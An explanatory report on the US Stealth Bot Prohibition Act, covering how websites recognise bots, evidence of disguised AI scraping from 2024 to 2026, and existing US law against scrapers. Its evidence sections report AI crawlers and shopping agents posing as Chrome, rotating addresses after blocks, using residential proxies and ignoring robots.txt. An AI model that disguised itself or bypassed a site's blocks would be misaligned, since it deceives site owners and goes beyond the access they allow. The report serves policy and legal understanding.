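# The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act in the US Senate

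## The Senate bill in brief, and how websites recognize bots

The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act is a US Senate bill that would penalize people and companies who run web bots (software that visits websites automatically) under a hidden identity or disguise them as human visitors. Its main target is the collection of web pages for AI systems. Senators Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican, and Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, introduced it on 18 November 2026. The same day, the News/Media Alliance, the US publishers' trade association that leads the campaign for the bill, announced the support of 131 organizations in *Over 130 News, Content, and Tech Organizations Back AI Bot Transparency Bill* (2026). The organizations signed a letter asking other senators to co-sponsor the bill, according to Editor and Publisher's *Over 130 news, content and tech organizations back AI bot transparency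 bill*. The bill's opponents describe its mechanism much as its supporters do. Daly and Noble (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, say in *The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act Doesn’t Target Bad Bots* that bots would have to identify themselves, which would make it easier for sites to block the bad ones.

To block a bot, a site first has to recognize it, and it has less to go on than one might expect.

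### What reaches the website

When someone clicks a link to a news article, the browser sends a short text message, called an HTTP request, to the server, the computer that hosts the site. The request names the page and includes lines called headers, which give details such as the reader's language and the file formats the browser can display. The server then sends back the page.

A bot sends requests in the same form as a browser, but without a person operating it, and the protocol doesn't require the sender to disclose whether a person is present. A crawler is a bot that requests a page, stores the text, picks out the links, and requests those pages next. Using software to copy content from web pages in this way is called scraping.

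So the server has the address the request came from, any information in the request about its sender, and, if it keeps records, the pattern of that sender's requests over time.

### The user-agent string

One of the headers is the user-agent string, a line of text that names the software making the request. MDN's *User-Agent*, a page of reference documentation for web developers, gives an example from Google's Chrome browser on a Linux computer. Shortened in the middle, it reads:

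```
Mozilla/5.0 (X11; Linux x86_64) ... Chrome/51.0.2704.103 Safari/537.36
```

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes the string for GPTBot, the crawler that collects pages for training its models. Leaving off a link at the end, which leads to a page about the bot, it reads:

```
Mozilla/5.0 AppleWebKit/537.36 (KHTML, like Gecko); compatible; GPTBot/1.4
```

Only the word "GPTBot" matters for recognizing the crawler. Most of the string is there for historical reasons. Web developers used to search it for a familiar browser name and serve different pages depending on what they found, so browser makers added each other's names. Almost every browser sends "Mozilla/5.0", and Chrome's string includes the name of Safari, Apple's competing browser. MDN's *Browser detection using the user agent* describes such browsers as "lying".

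The user-agent string of OpenAI's search crawler, OAI-SearchBot, is even closer to a browser's. It is a complete Chrome string for a Mac, with the bot's name and a link added at the end. Without that addition, a website could not use this header to distinguish the crawler from a person using Chrome on a Mac.

A bot's name is easy to delete from its user-agent string. The sender writes the string, and the request contains nothing the server can check it against. For example, curl, a common command-line tool for fetching pages, sends its own name and version number by default, but a single option replaces them with any text the user likes. API Evangelist, a site that catalogs web interfaces, describes a user-agent as "a string the agent chose". Operators can also use another bot's name. Tobitt (2026), in *UK news industry backs law to stop deceptive AI scraping*, reports that some scrapers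 pose as humans while others label themselves as a Google bot. The Google label is a sensible disguise because few publishers want to block the crawler that puts them in Google's search results.

Although the user-agent string is a weak identifier, the House version of the bill, the *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), mentions "a valid and accurate user-agent string" as a way for a bot to identify itself.

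### Addresses and behavior

The IP address is the number that identifies a connection on the internet, and the server needs it to send the page back. It is harder to fake than the string because a bot that gave a false address would never receive the page. OpenAI, for example, publishes a list of IP addresses for each of its bots, so a site that receives a request in GPTBot's name can check whether the address is on the list. If it isn't, somebody else is probably using the name.

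The check can expose a false GPTBot but not a bot that sends Chrome's string, because nobody publishes a list of human readers' addresses. A site can instead look at the kind of network behind an address. Few people read the news from a rented machine in a data center, so a "Chrome browser" there looks suspicious, while one on a home broadband line looks normal.

Bots can get around that with a residential proxy, a service that routes their traffic through home internet connections so that they appear to be ordinary households. Digiday's *WTF is a stealth crawler?* lists both disguises, the generic browser string and the residential address. The residential address is real, and the page does travel to that house first, but the address doesn't belong to whoever wanted the page.

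The remaining way to recognize a bot is by its behavior. A person spends a minute or two on an article before opening another, while a crawler may request several hundred articles in that time and never load a picture. Many sites also run small scripts in the visitor's browser that read details such as screen size and installed fonts, which together make up a browser fingerprint. Sites can recognize a crude bot because it doesn't run scripts at all.

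A determined operator can remove most of these clues by slowing the bot down, spreading its requests over thousands of addresses, or having it drive a real browser. Some of the same clues are also disappearing from human traffic, which makes careful humans and careful bots increasingly hard to tell apart. Mozilla's *Keeping the web open and private in the bot era* points out that browsers that protect people from tracking by hiding IP addresses and restricting fingerprinting also remove signals that anti-abuse systems rely on.

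### Robots.txt

Website owners had trouble with crawlers long before AI companies ran any. In 1994 crawlers were overwhelming the webmaster Martijn Koster's site, so he came up with robots.txt, a public file in which a site lists the pages that bots should leave alone. Search engines and other crawler operators adopted the idea, and it worked as an informal standard for more than 20 years (Illyes, *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*). In September 2022, *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues, 2022) formalized the rules as a proposed standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards.

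A very small robots.txt file might contain these three lines:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
Allow: /press/
```

The first line names the crawler. The second blocks the whole site, because the path of every page begins with a slash. The third exempts the press release folder. When two rules match the same page, the longer one applies, so GPTBot may fetch only the press releases.

A crawler that follows the standard downloads this file first and looks for a group of rules under its own name. If it finds none, it looks for a group under an asterisk, which covers every crawler without a group of its own. If that is missing too, no rules apply. The three lines above would keep GPTBot out of the news pages but let every other crawler take the whole site, including new crawlers the owner doesn't know about. In a September 2026 sample of 668,523 websites, about 13% had rules for AI crawlers,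 according to specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers*.

All of this checking happens inside the crawler. The server only supplies the file, and if the crawler then requests a forbidden article, the server supplies that too. Koster and colleagues write that crawlers "are requested to honor" the rules, which are "not a form of access authorization". They advise owners who want real control over a page to use a real security measure, such as a password, and warn that listing a private folder in robots.txt publicly reveals its location. The many capitalized MUSTs in the standard only define what a crawler has to do to conform, and no technical barrier stops a crawler that doesn't.

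Robots.txt also relies on crawlers to identify themselves, as the user-agent string does, because the operator chooses the name the crawler looks for in the file. Ordinary browsers don't consult the file, and it contains no rules for a bot that poses as one.

### What AI companies do with the pages

A publisher's view of a crawler depends a good deal on what happens to the page afterwards. Several AI companies run a separately named bot for each use, which Cloudflare's *Bot reference* sorts into categories. (Cloudflare's network sits between many websites and their visitors, and filters traffic for them.)

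| Operator | Training | Search indexing | Visits for a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot | OAI-SearchBot | ChatGPT-User |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot | Claude-SearchBot | Claude-User |
| Perplexity | none listed | PerplexityBot | Perplexity-User |

In training, the developer copies pages in bulk and adjusts a model until it predicts their text well. The model can then use what it learned without anyone returning to the site. The publisher bears the cost of serving the pages and gets no reader in return. Bailey and Vartanian (2026), who argue against the bill in *Breaking the Open Web Won’t Stop the Bad Bots*, still call this a legitimate grievance, since chatbots trained on a site's content may then deprive the site of referral traffic and advertising revenue.

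Search indexing gives websites more in return than training does. OpenAI catalogs pages so that its system can find and link to them, and some of the people who see a link will click it. A site that blocks OAI-SearchBot won't appear in ChatGPT's search answers, although it can still appear as a navigational link. The settings for OAI-SearchBot and GPTBot are independent, so a newspaper that wants visitors from search but doesn't want its articles used for training can allow the first and block the second.

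Retrieval is harder to judge. The system fetches a page when a user asks a question and uses it to write an answer. The publisher may gain a citation and a click, or the answer may be good enough that the user never visits. News publishers have particular reason to worry because they sell fresh information, which a model can't have learned in training. Robots.txt may not help them. OpenAI says the file's rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User because a person initiates the visit.

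AI agents carry out tasks on websites for a user, and Brown (2026) notes in *What the proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could mean beyond AI scraping* that such visits are increasingly common. A shop may welcome an agent that buys something for a customer, but a newspaper funded by advertising earns nothing from an agent that reads an article and skips the ads.

Many bots have nothing to do with AI, and a publisher may want to allow those too. The Internet Archive (2026), a nonprofit digital library, mentions that libraries use bots to save disappearing websites, researchers use them to study the web and test its security, and journalists use them to investigate companies.

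A bot's name doesn't always reveal its purpose, either. If a site allows both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI may use one crawl for both training and search. If the bot belongs to an intermediary that resells what it collects, as Digiday describes, the publisher can't tell which AI company will get the page. Tobitt adds that publishers who don't know how a company is using their work are poorly placed to negotiate a price for it. The House version of the bill accordingly calls for disclosure of a bot's purpose, such as training, search indexing or retrieval, as well as its identity.

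### Asking a bot to stay out, and blocking it

A line in robots.txt is a request to the crawler's operator. Blocking means that the server, or a filtering service in front of it, refuses to send the page. A site can easily block a declared bot by adding a rule that returns an error whenever the user-agent string contains, for example, "GPTBot". The rule works whether or not the operator respects robots.txt, but it stops working if the bot sends a different string.

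A site has to guess whether a visitor is an undeclared bot, and most of its tools for stopping bots also affect people. It can limit how many pages one IP address may request in a given time (a rate limit), though a bot spread over thousands of household connections can stay under the limit on each. It can also show a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software), require a login, or block the visitor. Mozilla reports that ordinary users now encounter more of all these obstacles, and that many websites block all traffic from VPNs, which people use to hide their IP addresses.

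Bots cost websites money too. Amelia Binder of the media company Axel Springer says in AdExchanger's *A New Bill Targets ‘Bad Bots’ That Scrape Websites Without Permission* that bot management accounts for 25% of hosting costs at Politico, which Axel Springer owns. AdExchanger also reports that Reddit planned to test a version of its site that only logged-in users can see, partly to keep AI companies from scraping it.

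Engineers have started work on cryptographic signatures that would let a bot prove its identity instead of just stating it. A valid signature could show that a request really comes from GPTBot, but a missing one would show very little, since human visitors don't send signatures either.

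## The evidence of disguised AI scraping, 2024 to 2026

A well-disguised bot looks like a human reader in the server's records, so nobody can simply count such bots. The evidence comes from people who set traps for them and from companies that count the bots they detect. Most of those companies sell protection against bots, which gives them a reason to make the problem look big, though their numbers may still be right. University researchers don't have that incentive, but they have tested only a small number of AI systems.

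The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act is mainly about bots that disguise themselves, but many of the statistics in this debate are about bots that ignore robots.txt, or about bots in general. A site can easily block a bot that ignores robots.txt but uses its real name, but not one that identifies itself as Chrome.

### Cloudflare's test of Perplexity

The best-known case dates from August 2025 and concerns Perplexity, whose AI search engine answers questions by reading web pages. Some Cloudflare customers complained that Perplexity was still getting their pages after they had barred it in robots.txt and set firewall rules against both of its declared bots, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User. Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025) describes how the company confirmed that the firewall was stopping the declared bots, then set up a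 test to catch undeclared crawlers.

Cloudflare set up websites on several newly bought domains. No search engine had indexed the sites, and Cloudflare had not made them public in any way a crawler could discover. Their robots.txt files disallowed all bots, and firewall rules blocked Perplexity's declared bots. Cloudflare then asked Perplexity about the sites, and the answers described their contents in detail. Since there was no search index or news story to copy from, Perplexity must have fetched the pages itself or got them from someone who fetched them on its behalf.

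In Cloudflare's logs, Perplexity appeared to get around blocks by disguising its crawler as an ordinary browser. When a site blocked the declared bot, requests arrived with the user-agent string of Chrome on a Mac, from IP addresses outside Perplexity's published range. The addresses and networks changed as the blocks took effect. Cloudflare says it saw the same crawler on tens of thousands of domains and put its traffic at 3 to 6 million requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million from Perplexity's declared bot. By those figures, between a tenth and a quarter of Perplexity's requests were disguised. When Cloudflare managed to block the disguised crawler too, Perplexity's answers became vaguer.

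Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT for comparison. ChatGPT-User downloaded robots.txt, which disallowed it, and stopped. Cloudflare then removed that rule and served a block page instead. ChatGPT-User stopped again, and no other bot requested the page afterward.

Perplexity responded in *Agents or Bots?* (2025) by contrasting the indexing bots of the early web with AI assistants that act for a user. Fast Company Middle East noted that the company didn't deny bypassing robots.txt. Perplexity argued that if a site would show a page to a person, the site should also show it to a bot working for that person.

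According to PC Gamer's *Cloudflare calls out Perplexity for hiding crawling activity*, Perplexity also said that Cloudflare had either wanted publicity or mistaken someone else's traffic for Perplexity's. Perplexity attributed the requests to BrowserBase, a company that rents cloud browsers to many customers, and said its own use of BrowserBase came to fewer than 45,000 requests a day.

If that is true, Cloudflare overstated the disguised traffic by a factor of at least 65. Outsiders can't check this, because Cloudflare says only that it recognized the crawler through "a combination of machine learning and network signals". The trap is harder to explain away, because somebody fetched those pages for Perplexity after the sites had refused its declared bots. It makes little difference to a publisher whether that was Perplexity or a contractor. As Daring Fireball (2025), a technology blog,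 pointed out, the argument about users also doesn't explain why ChatGPT, which fetches pages for users too, stopped at the same barriers.

Cloudflare has a commercial interest here because it sells bot management, and it used the post to tell customers which of its settings would stop the crawler. It also didn't say how many test sites or questions it used, and it predicted that Perplexity's behavior would change as soon as the post came out. So the test is decent evidence of what Perplexity was doing in the summer of 2025, but rather weak evidence of what it does today.

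### Tests by university researchers

In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) ran two websites and asked several AI services questions about pages on them between September and November 2026. They gave each service a slightly different web address for the same page, so they could trace a request for that address to the service regardless of the bot's user-agent string.

The fetchers of OpenAI and Anthropic identified themselves by name, typically sent one request per question, and came from one or two cloud networks. The fetcher of xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, sent browser user-agent strings instead. It made a median of six requests per question, and its requests came from more than a thousand networks. Of 100 of these requests that the researchers checked by hand, only 38 came from hosting companies.

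This is better evidence of disguise than Cloudflare had against Perplexity, because the marked address ties a request to a service without guesswork about fingerprints. Chen and colleagues have also released their code and data. The spread of addresses is what one would expect from a residential proxy service, though an address alone doesn't show who arranged the connection.

The researchers also checked whether the fetchers requested robots.txt. Anthropic's fetcher had requested the file within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests. The researchers saw no such request from ChatGPT-User, and none that they could attribute to xAI. They conclude that OpenAI and xAI don't honor robots.txt. The test didn't quite establish this, because the files on the researchers' sites allowed all bots, but a fetcher that never reads the file is unlikely to follow it.

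This is a change from Cloudflare's test a year earlier, and OpenAI made it openly. PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed the language about ChatGPT-User complying with robots.txt from its documentation in December 2025. By the publishers' standard, ChatGPT-User violates robots.txt, but it isn't disguised.

In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) traced chatbots' answers back to the scrapers that supplied the information. They set up 20 websites that showed each visiting scraper slightly different details. One scraper might read that Alice comes from New York, and another that she comes from Los Angeles. The researchers then asked 18 chatbots about the sites. If a chatbot kept repeating the details shown to one scraper, it had presumably got its information from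 that scraper.

Many of the chatbots relied on scrapers that presented themselves as ordinary browsers, and some of these scrapers switched between several browser strings. Chatbots also often repeated details that the sites had given only to search engines' crawlers. Once a search engine had indexed a site, barring AI scrapers or taking the site offline did little to keep its content out of the chatbots' answers, which makes robots.txt a poor defense even against bots that don't disguise themselves.

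Earlier studies were more favorable to the AI companies. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) cites research in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl (a nonprofit that publishes large collections of web pages) obeyed robots.txt. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) summarizes one study in which the major AI crawlers generally complied, and another that found moderate compliance and attributed some violations to impostors using a known bot's name.

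The studies disagree mostly because they covered different bots. A large company's training crawler visits sites under a well-known name, and the company has a reputation to protect. The 2026 tests covered retrieval, where the company can say that a user asked for the page and may buy the page from someone else. Publishers who complain about "AI bots" usually mean both training crawlers and retrieval bots.

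A site with enough information can tell some of these visitors apart. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) compared visits from six AI agent frameworks with those from crawlers and people. A classifier that combined request timing, details of the encrypted connection, headers, and behavior on the page sorted every visit correctly, though no single clue was enough. However, the human volunteers all used the researchers' laptop, to protect their privacy. Real readers use thousands of combinations of device, browser and network, so the classifier is unlikely to be 100% accurate with them.

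### Declared bots that ignore robots.txt

The most widely quoted figures on compliance come from TollBit, a company that monitors bots on publishers' sites, sells publishers a way to charge bots for access, and supports the bill. Its latest data cover the first half of 2026. PPC Land reports that about 15% of the AI retrieval bots TollBit identified on European sites reached pages that robots.txt disallowed. ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and Youbot each did so on nearly half of the European sites that had barred them by name.

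TollBit counts any request for a forbidden page as a bypass, whatever the bot operator's stated policy. This is a fair measure of what publishers want and don't get, but it makes some comparisons odd, because a bot can only break a rule that a publisher has written. Only 9% of the European sites bar Claude-User, compared with 26% in North America, and a bot that few publishers have heard of will have a clean record almost regardless of how it behaves.

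TollBit could identify these bots, so a law against disguise would not affect most of this 15% unless Congress also required bots to obey robots.txt.

AI bots seem to be bypassing robots.txt more often. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) found that 13.26% of AI bot requests did so in the second quarter of 2025, about four times the earlier level. This is a share of requests, while the European figure is a share of fetchers, so the two do not show a rise from 13% to 15%.

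The traffic itself has grown faster. TollBit counted one AI visit for every 200 human visits at the start of 2025, one for every 50 by the second quarter, and one for every 31 by the fourth. In the first half of 2026, it counted more than 22 billion AI scrapes among 987 billion visits, or a little over 2%, according to Digiday's *Condé Nast, Hearst among 300 media execs to push federal ‘bad bots’*. That count excludes any scrapes TollBit did not detect.

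### Scraping for hire

AI companies can hire vendors to run disguised bots for them. TollBit has catalogued nearly 40 vendors that fetch web pages for customers or supply some of the tools for doing so. Some rent out home internet connections, some run browsers in the cloud, and others handle the whole job and deliver the text. TollBit's *The Data Acquisition Stack Scraping Your Site* (2026) puts the price of the more advanced services at up to $22.50 per 1,000 pages. TollBit guesses that a popular AI product would spend tens of millions of dollars a year at such prices.

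TollBit bought top-tier subscriptions to several of these services and tested them on 30 well-known publishers' sites, about half of which had paywalls. Some of the scrapers retrieved complete articles from behind a paywall, and the scrapers failed completely in only three cases. TollBit also ran them on its own server so it could read the logs. None of the scrapers checked robots.txt before taking the page, and all of them identified themselves as a current version of Chrome.

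TollBit sells a tool for running the same test, so it had an incentive to pick services that would do well. But the logs do show that companies sell disguised scraping to anyone with a credit card. Reddit and Google have both sued companies in this business.

Residential proxies help scraping bots pass as ordinary visitors by spreading their requests over many home internet connections. The News/Media Alliance says many bot operators hijack people's devices for this purpose, but it gives no figures.

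TollBit's *New federal bill could help websites take control of their content* (2026) mentions Strava, an app for recording runs and bike rides, whose chief executive described an AI company that hid its scraping behind an intermediary. David Buttle, founder of the publisher coalition SPUR, told Digiday that AI companies already pay for content, but they pay the scraping services rather than the publishers.

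Nobody seems to know how large this resale market is. San Saba News' *Stop the Bad Bots*, an op-ed in favor of the House bill, calls it "multibillion-dollar" without giving a source. At TollBit's top price, two billion dollars would buy nearly 90 billion pages, about four times the number of AI scrapes TollBit counted in half a year across all the sites it analyzed. The figure therefore looks high as an estimate of what AI companies pay for scraped news, but it could be right if it includes scraping of shops and travel sites, or data that sells for much more than two cents a page.

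### Are there more bots than people?

When the House bill came out in July 2026, the News/Media Alliance wrote that researchers, whom it didn't name, "now say that there are more bots than people on the internet", and that most of those bots do harm. Both claims match the *Bad Bot Report* (2026) from Thales, a French technology group, in which bots made up 53% of web traffic in 2025, with 40% from "bad bots" and 13% from good ones.

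Thales sells bot protection under the Imperva brand, and its figures cover only the traffic it observes in that work. They count traffic rather than visitors. Its "bad bots" include programs that try stolen passwords on bank accounts, hold airline seats without paying for them, and fill shopping carts to make a product look sold out. The category also includes scrapers, but Thales doesn't say what share of the 40% they make up, and it lists AI crawlers among its examples of good bots. The 40% figure therefore doesn't show how much traffic comes from AI companies taking articles.

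The report's breakdown by industry is less dramatic but more useful for the publishers' case. On news sites, whose owners lead the campaign, 63% of traffic was human, 31% came from bad bots and 6% from good bots. Across all industries, Thales found that 41% of bad bot traffic came from bots that identified themselves as Chrome.

Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced in June 2026 that bots had overtaken people. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives Cloudflare's competing figure for the bot share, 57.5% of requests for web pages. People are still ahead when requests of every kind are counted. *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (TechnologyChecker, 2026) found a bot share of 35.49% for the third quarter of 2026, also in Cloudflare's data.

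| Source of the data | Period | What it covers | Bots' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thales | 2025 | Web traffic Thales observed | 53% |
| Cloudflare | June 2026 | Requests for web pages | 57.5% |
| Cloudflare | July to September 2026 | Requests of every kind | 35.5% |

The two Cloudflare figures probably differ because one counts only pages and the other counts every request. When a person opens an article, the browser requests the page and then dozens of pictures, fonts and scripts. Many bots request only the page. A person and such a bot reading the same article would each add one to the page count, but the person would add dozens to the request count.

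The June crossover may also be less significant than it sounded. Cloudflare's own review of 2025 found that non-AI bots made half of page requests at the start of that year, seven percentage points more than people did. In IBM's *The web's top user?*, the engineer Rynne Whitnah says that bots have in a sense outnumbered people online for a long time. Another IBM engineer, Sandi Besen, points out that a single research agent may run 20 searches, each an automated request, to answer one person's question.

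The numbers for AI bots alone are much smaller. In Cloudflare's review, they made an average of 4.2% of page requests in 2025. Googlebot, which Cloudflare counted separately because it collects pages for both search and AI, made another 4.5%. These figures cover only the bots Cloudflare could recognize as AI. Thales says a "much larger portion" of AI-driven automation goes unverified. That may be true, but a company can't have measured traffic it couldn't identify. Osmonbekov also cites a University of Bamberg study in which detection systems mistook 7% to 15% of real traffic for bots.

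### What the bots cost websites

Bots put load on websites even when they declare who they are. Large websites keep copies of popular pages on servers close to their readers, so delivering those pages takes few resources. Chen and colleagues cite Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, as saying that AI crawlers favor pages that people rarely read. The nearby servers have no copies of those pages, so the requests go to Wikimedia's main data centers. A crawler that works through a whole encyclopedia will send such requests constantly.

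Disguised bots cause the same sort of load, and detecting them adds to the expense. Amelia Binder told AdExchanger that a quarter of Politico's hosting costs goes to bot management, which Axel Springer hadn't budgeted for. She complained in particular about the volume of stealth bots, but the figure doesn't separate disguised bots from declared ones, or the cost of serving bots from the cost of blocking them. It also covers only one publisher and comes from an executive who is arguing for the bill.

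Smaller publishers describe the problem without giving figures. Conan Gallaty, who runs the Tampa Bay Times, told AdExchanger that unauthorized bots weigh down the network and that this "taxes our ability to serve customers". The San Saba News op-ed describes extra bandwidth charges, slow pages and outages at local papers, and says that libraries and web archives also report a sharp rise in bad bots. These complaints are plausible, since small sites have less spare capacity, but they don't show how common outages are or how much they cost.

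The load from a disguised bot has been easier to measure in the laboratory. In tests by Chen and colleagues, xAI's fetcher typically sent six requests when OpenAI's and Anthropic's each sent one. When the page didn't exist or the server refused access, xAI's fetcher sent between 4 and 14 requests, while the other two stopped after one. A server can ask a client to wait before trying again, but all the services ignored this, including those that identified themselves.

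When an AI answer replaces a visit, the publisher loses just as much revenue whether or not the bot disguised itself. TollBit found that AI applications supplied 0.12% of publishers' referral traffic, while Google supplied 80.5%. On sites without a licensing deal, the click-through rate from AI platforms fell from 0.8% to 0.27%. Cloudflare compares how many pages a company's declared bots request with how many visitors the company sends back. In the later part of 2025, Anthropic's bots requested roughly 25,000 to 100,000 pages for every visitor. OpenAI's ratio peaked at 3,700 to one, and Perplexity's was below 200 to one from September.

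Perplexity, which Cloudflare had accused of disguise, therefore sent publishers the most visitors relative to its requests of the three companies. The ratio wouldn't include its undeclared requests, but adding them would worsen it by less than a third, even if Cloudflare's disputed count is correct. Anthropic sent the fewest visitors relative to its requests, even though its fetcher was the only one to read robots.txt in the tests by Chen and colleagues.

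These ratios are hard to convert into a dollar amount. TollBit's data show human traffic to publishers' sites rising by 1% in the third quarter of 2025 and falling by 5% in the fourth, according to Digiday, but AI answers are only one possible reason, and blocking AI crawlers may itself reduce a site's readership. Publishers plan to recover the money through licensing. Danielle Coffey, who heads the News/Media Alliance, told Digiday that the bill is "a means to an end": once bots have to identify themselves, publishers can block them and then sell AI companies a license for access.

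## What existing law offered against scrapers before the bill

Before the bill, no federal statute required a bot to identify itself to a website. Site owners who wanted to sue over disguised scraping had to rely on laws written for other purposes, one of which predates computers. They could also sue for copyright infringement, as many publishers have, but those suits concern the copying and generally don't depend on whether the crawler identified itself as GPTBot or Chrome. The AI company can also argue that the copying was fair use, a defense that permits some unlicensed uses.

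### Computer fraud and public pages

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking law of 1986, punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization" and obtains information from it. Victims can sue if they lost at least $5,000 within a year. But a public web page is open to everyone, so it is hard to say what authorization a disguised bot lacks, even after the site has told its operator to stay away.

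The leading case is hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn. hiQ scraped public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers predictions about which of their staff might leave. When LinkedIn demanded in a 2017 letter that it stop, hiQ sued to keep its access. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, sided with hiQ in 2019. The Supreme Court told the Ninth Circuit to reconsider in light of Van Buren v. United States (2021), which had compared authorization to a gate that is either up or down. In April 2022 the Ninth Circuit reached the same result. A page that anyone can read without a password has no gate, so a scraper probably doesn't violate the CFAA by reading it, even after a warning letter.

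The ruling protects scrapers less than its reputation suggests. The case was at an early stage, so the court asked only whether hiQ had raised serious questions. Courts in other parts of the country don't have to follow the ruling. In November 2022, the trial judge found that LinkedIn's user agreement prohibited the scraping, and hiQ then accepted a $500,000 judgment and an order to stop.

Under hiQ, the CFAA does little to protect a news publisher's free articles. Articles behind a subscriber login are better protected because the login restricts access. Many paywalls are less strict. Some, for example, let each new visitor read a few articles, and it is uncertain whether a bot that repeatedly poses as a new visitor has bypassed an access restriction.

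### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

Amazon tested the CFAA on pages behind a login, where it had a helpful precedent. According to Mondaq, a publisher of legal commentary, the Ninth Circuit held in Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016) that a platform can revoke an outside company's access even if users have shared their passwords with that company, and that the company violates the CFAA if it continues after a cease-and-desist letter.

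The dispute concerned Comet, Perplexity's browser, which includes an AI agent, the Assistant, that can log into a customer's Amazon account and shop there. In a letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) alleged that Perplexity had hidden the agent by misidentifying Comet as Google Chrome. Amazon asked Perplexity to be open about the agent and blocked the agent when Perplexity refused. Amazon said that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around the block.

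Amazon sued Perplexity over its AI shopping agent in November 2025. Perplexity replied that Amazon's real objection was that AI agents "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of Amazon's accounts while the case went on. She found that the agent needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's, as Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains. The Ninth Circuit paused the order about a week later, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported, and threw it out on 4 August.

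Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the appeals court's description of how the Assistant works. The Assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the store. The user's own computer contacts Amazon. The judges concluded that the user, rather than Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers, and that Perplexity was therefore unlikely to be liable. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) had urged the court to adopt this reading and called it legally and technically correct.

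*Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) describes two further steps in the argument. The CFAA applies to "whoever" gains access, and the court held that a software tool, however advanced, isn't a person. The CFAA is also a criminal law, so courts resolve doubts about it in the defendant's favor. The judges worried that under Amazon's theory ordinary customers could face prosecution for using an agent.

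The Assistant's alleged disguise as Chrome didn't help Amazon, because the court had decided that Perplexity accessed nothing.

In Amazon's case against Perplexity, the court limited its holding to the CFAA and the Assistant on the evidence it had, and it explicitly left tort claims open. A crawler that runs on an AI company's own servers, with no user's computer in between, is also a different case from the one the court decided. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, therefore goes too far in concluding that retailers and publishers now face agent traffic that no statute lets them bar. The court also said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. In a comment on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where this leaves those users, since Amazon might now have claims against its own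 customers.

The Ninth Circuit refused on 10 September to give Amazon another chance to block Perplexity, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). By then Amazon had blocked Meta's AI assistant, Muse, which Amazon says likewise doesn't identify itself while browsing. Constantin notes that both moves relied on contract law instead of hacking law. Customers who used Muse to shop saw a popup reminding them that they had agreed to Amazon's conditions of use.

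At a hearing on 20 November, the trial judge indicated that at least one of Amazon's claims, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). In the newest ruling, about ten days later, the judge dismissed part of the amended complaint but let Amazon proceed with its claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads, which Amazon still has to prove (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 1 December).

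### Trespass to chattels

Trespass to chattels is an old common-law claim against someone who interferes with another person's movable property. A server counts as movable property, so a site's owner can argue that an unwanted bot is using the server without permission. The owner must show that the bot caused harm, but the claim doesn't depend on a password or a contract.

In eBay v. Bidder's Edge (2000), the defendant ran a website that collected listings from many auction sites and sent eBay about 100,000 requests a day. When eBay blocked its addresses, Bidder's Edge switched to proxy servers, much as scrapers do now. By eBay's figures, these were at most about 1.5% of all requests to its site, and eBay didn't show that they had slowed the site down. A federal judge in California nevertheless ordered Bidder's Edge to stop. He reasoned that if he allowed one such crawler, others would follow,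 and together they could overload eBay.

Three years later the California Supreme Court made such claims harder to win. Ken Hamidi, a former Intel employee, had sent six rounds of critical emails to thousands of Intel's staff. Intel's computers handled the messages without trouble. In Intel v. Hamidi the court ruled 4–3 that Intel had no claim, because trespass requires damage to the computer system or interference with how it works. It also refused to count Intel's effort to block the emails as damage. The majority said the eBay decision rested on the threat of overload.

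This favors disguised scrapers, because the slow, scattered requests that help them avoid detection also put little strain on any one site. Hamidi suggests that a California court wouldn't count a publisher's spending on bot-detection software as harm, and that may be Politico's main expense. When many bots together slow a site down, the publisher has to show how much of the damage the defendant's bot caused.

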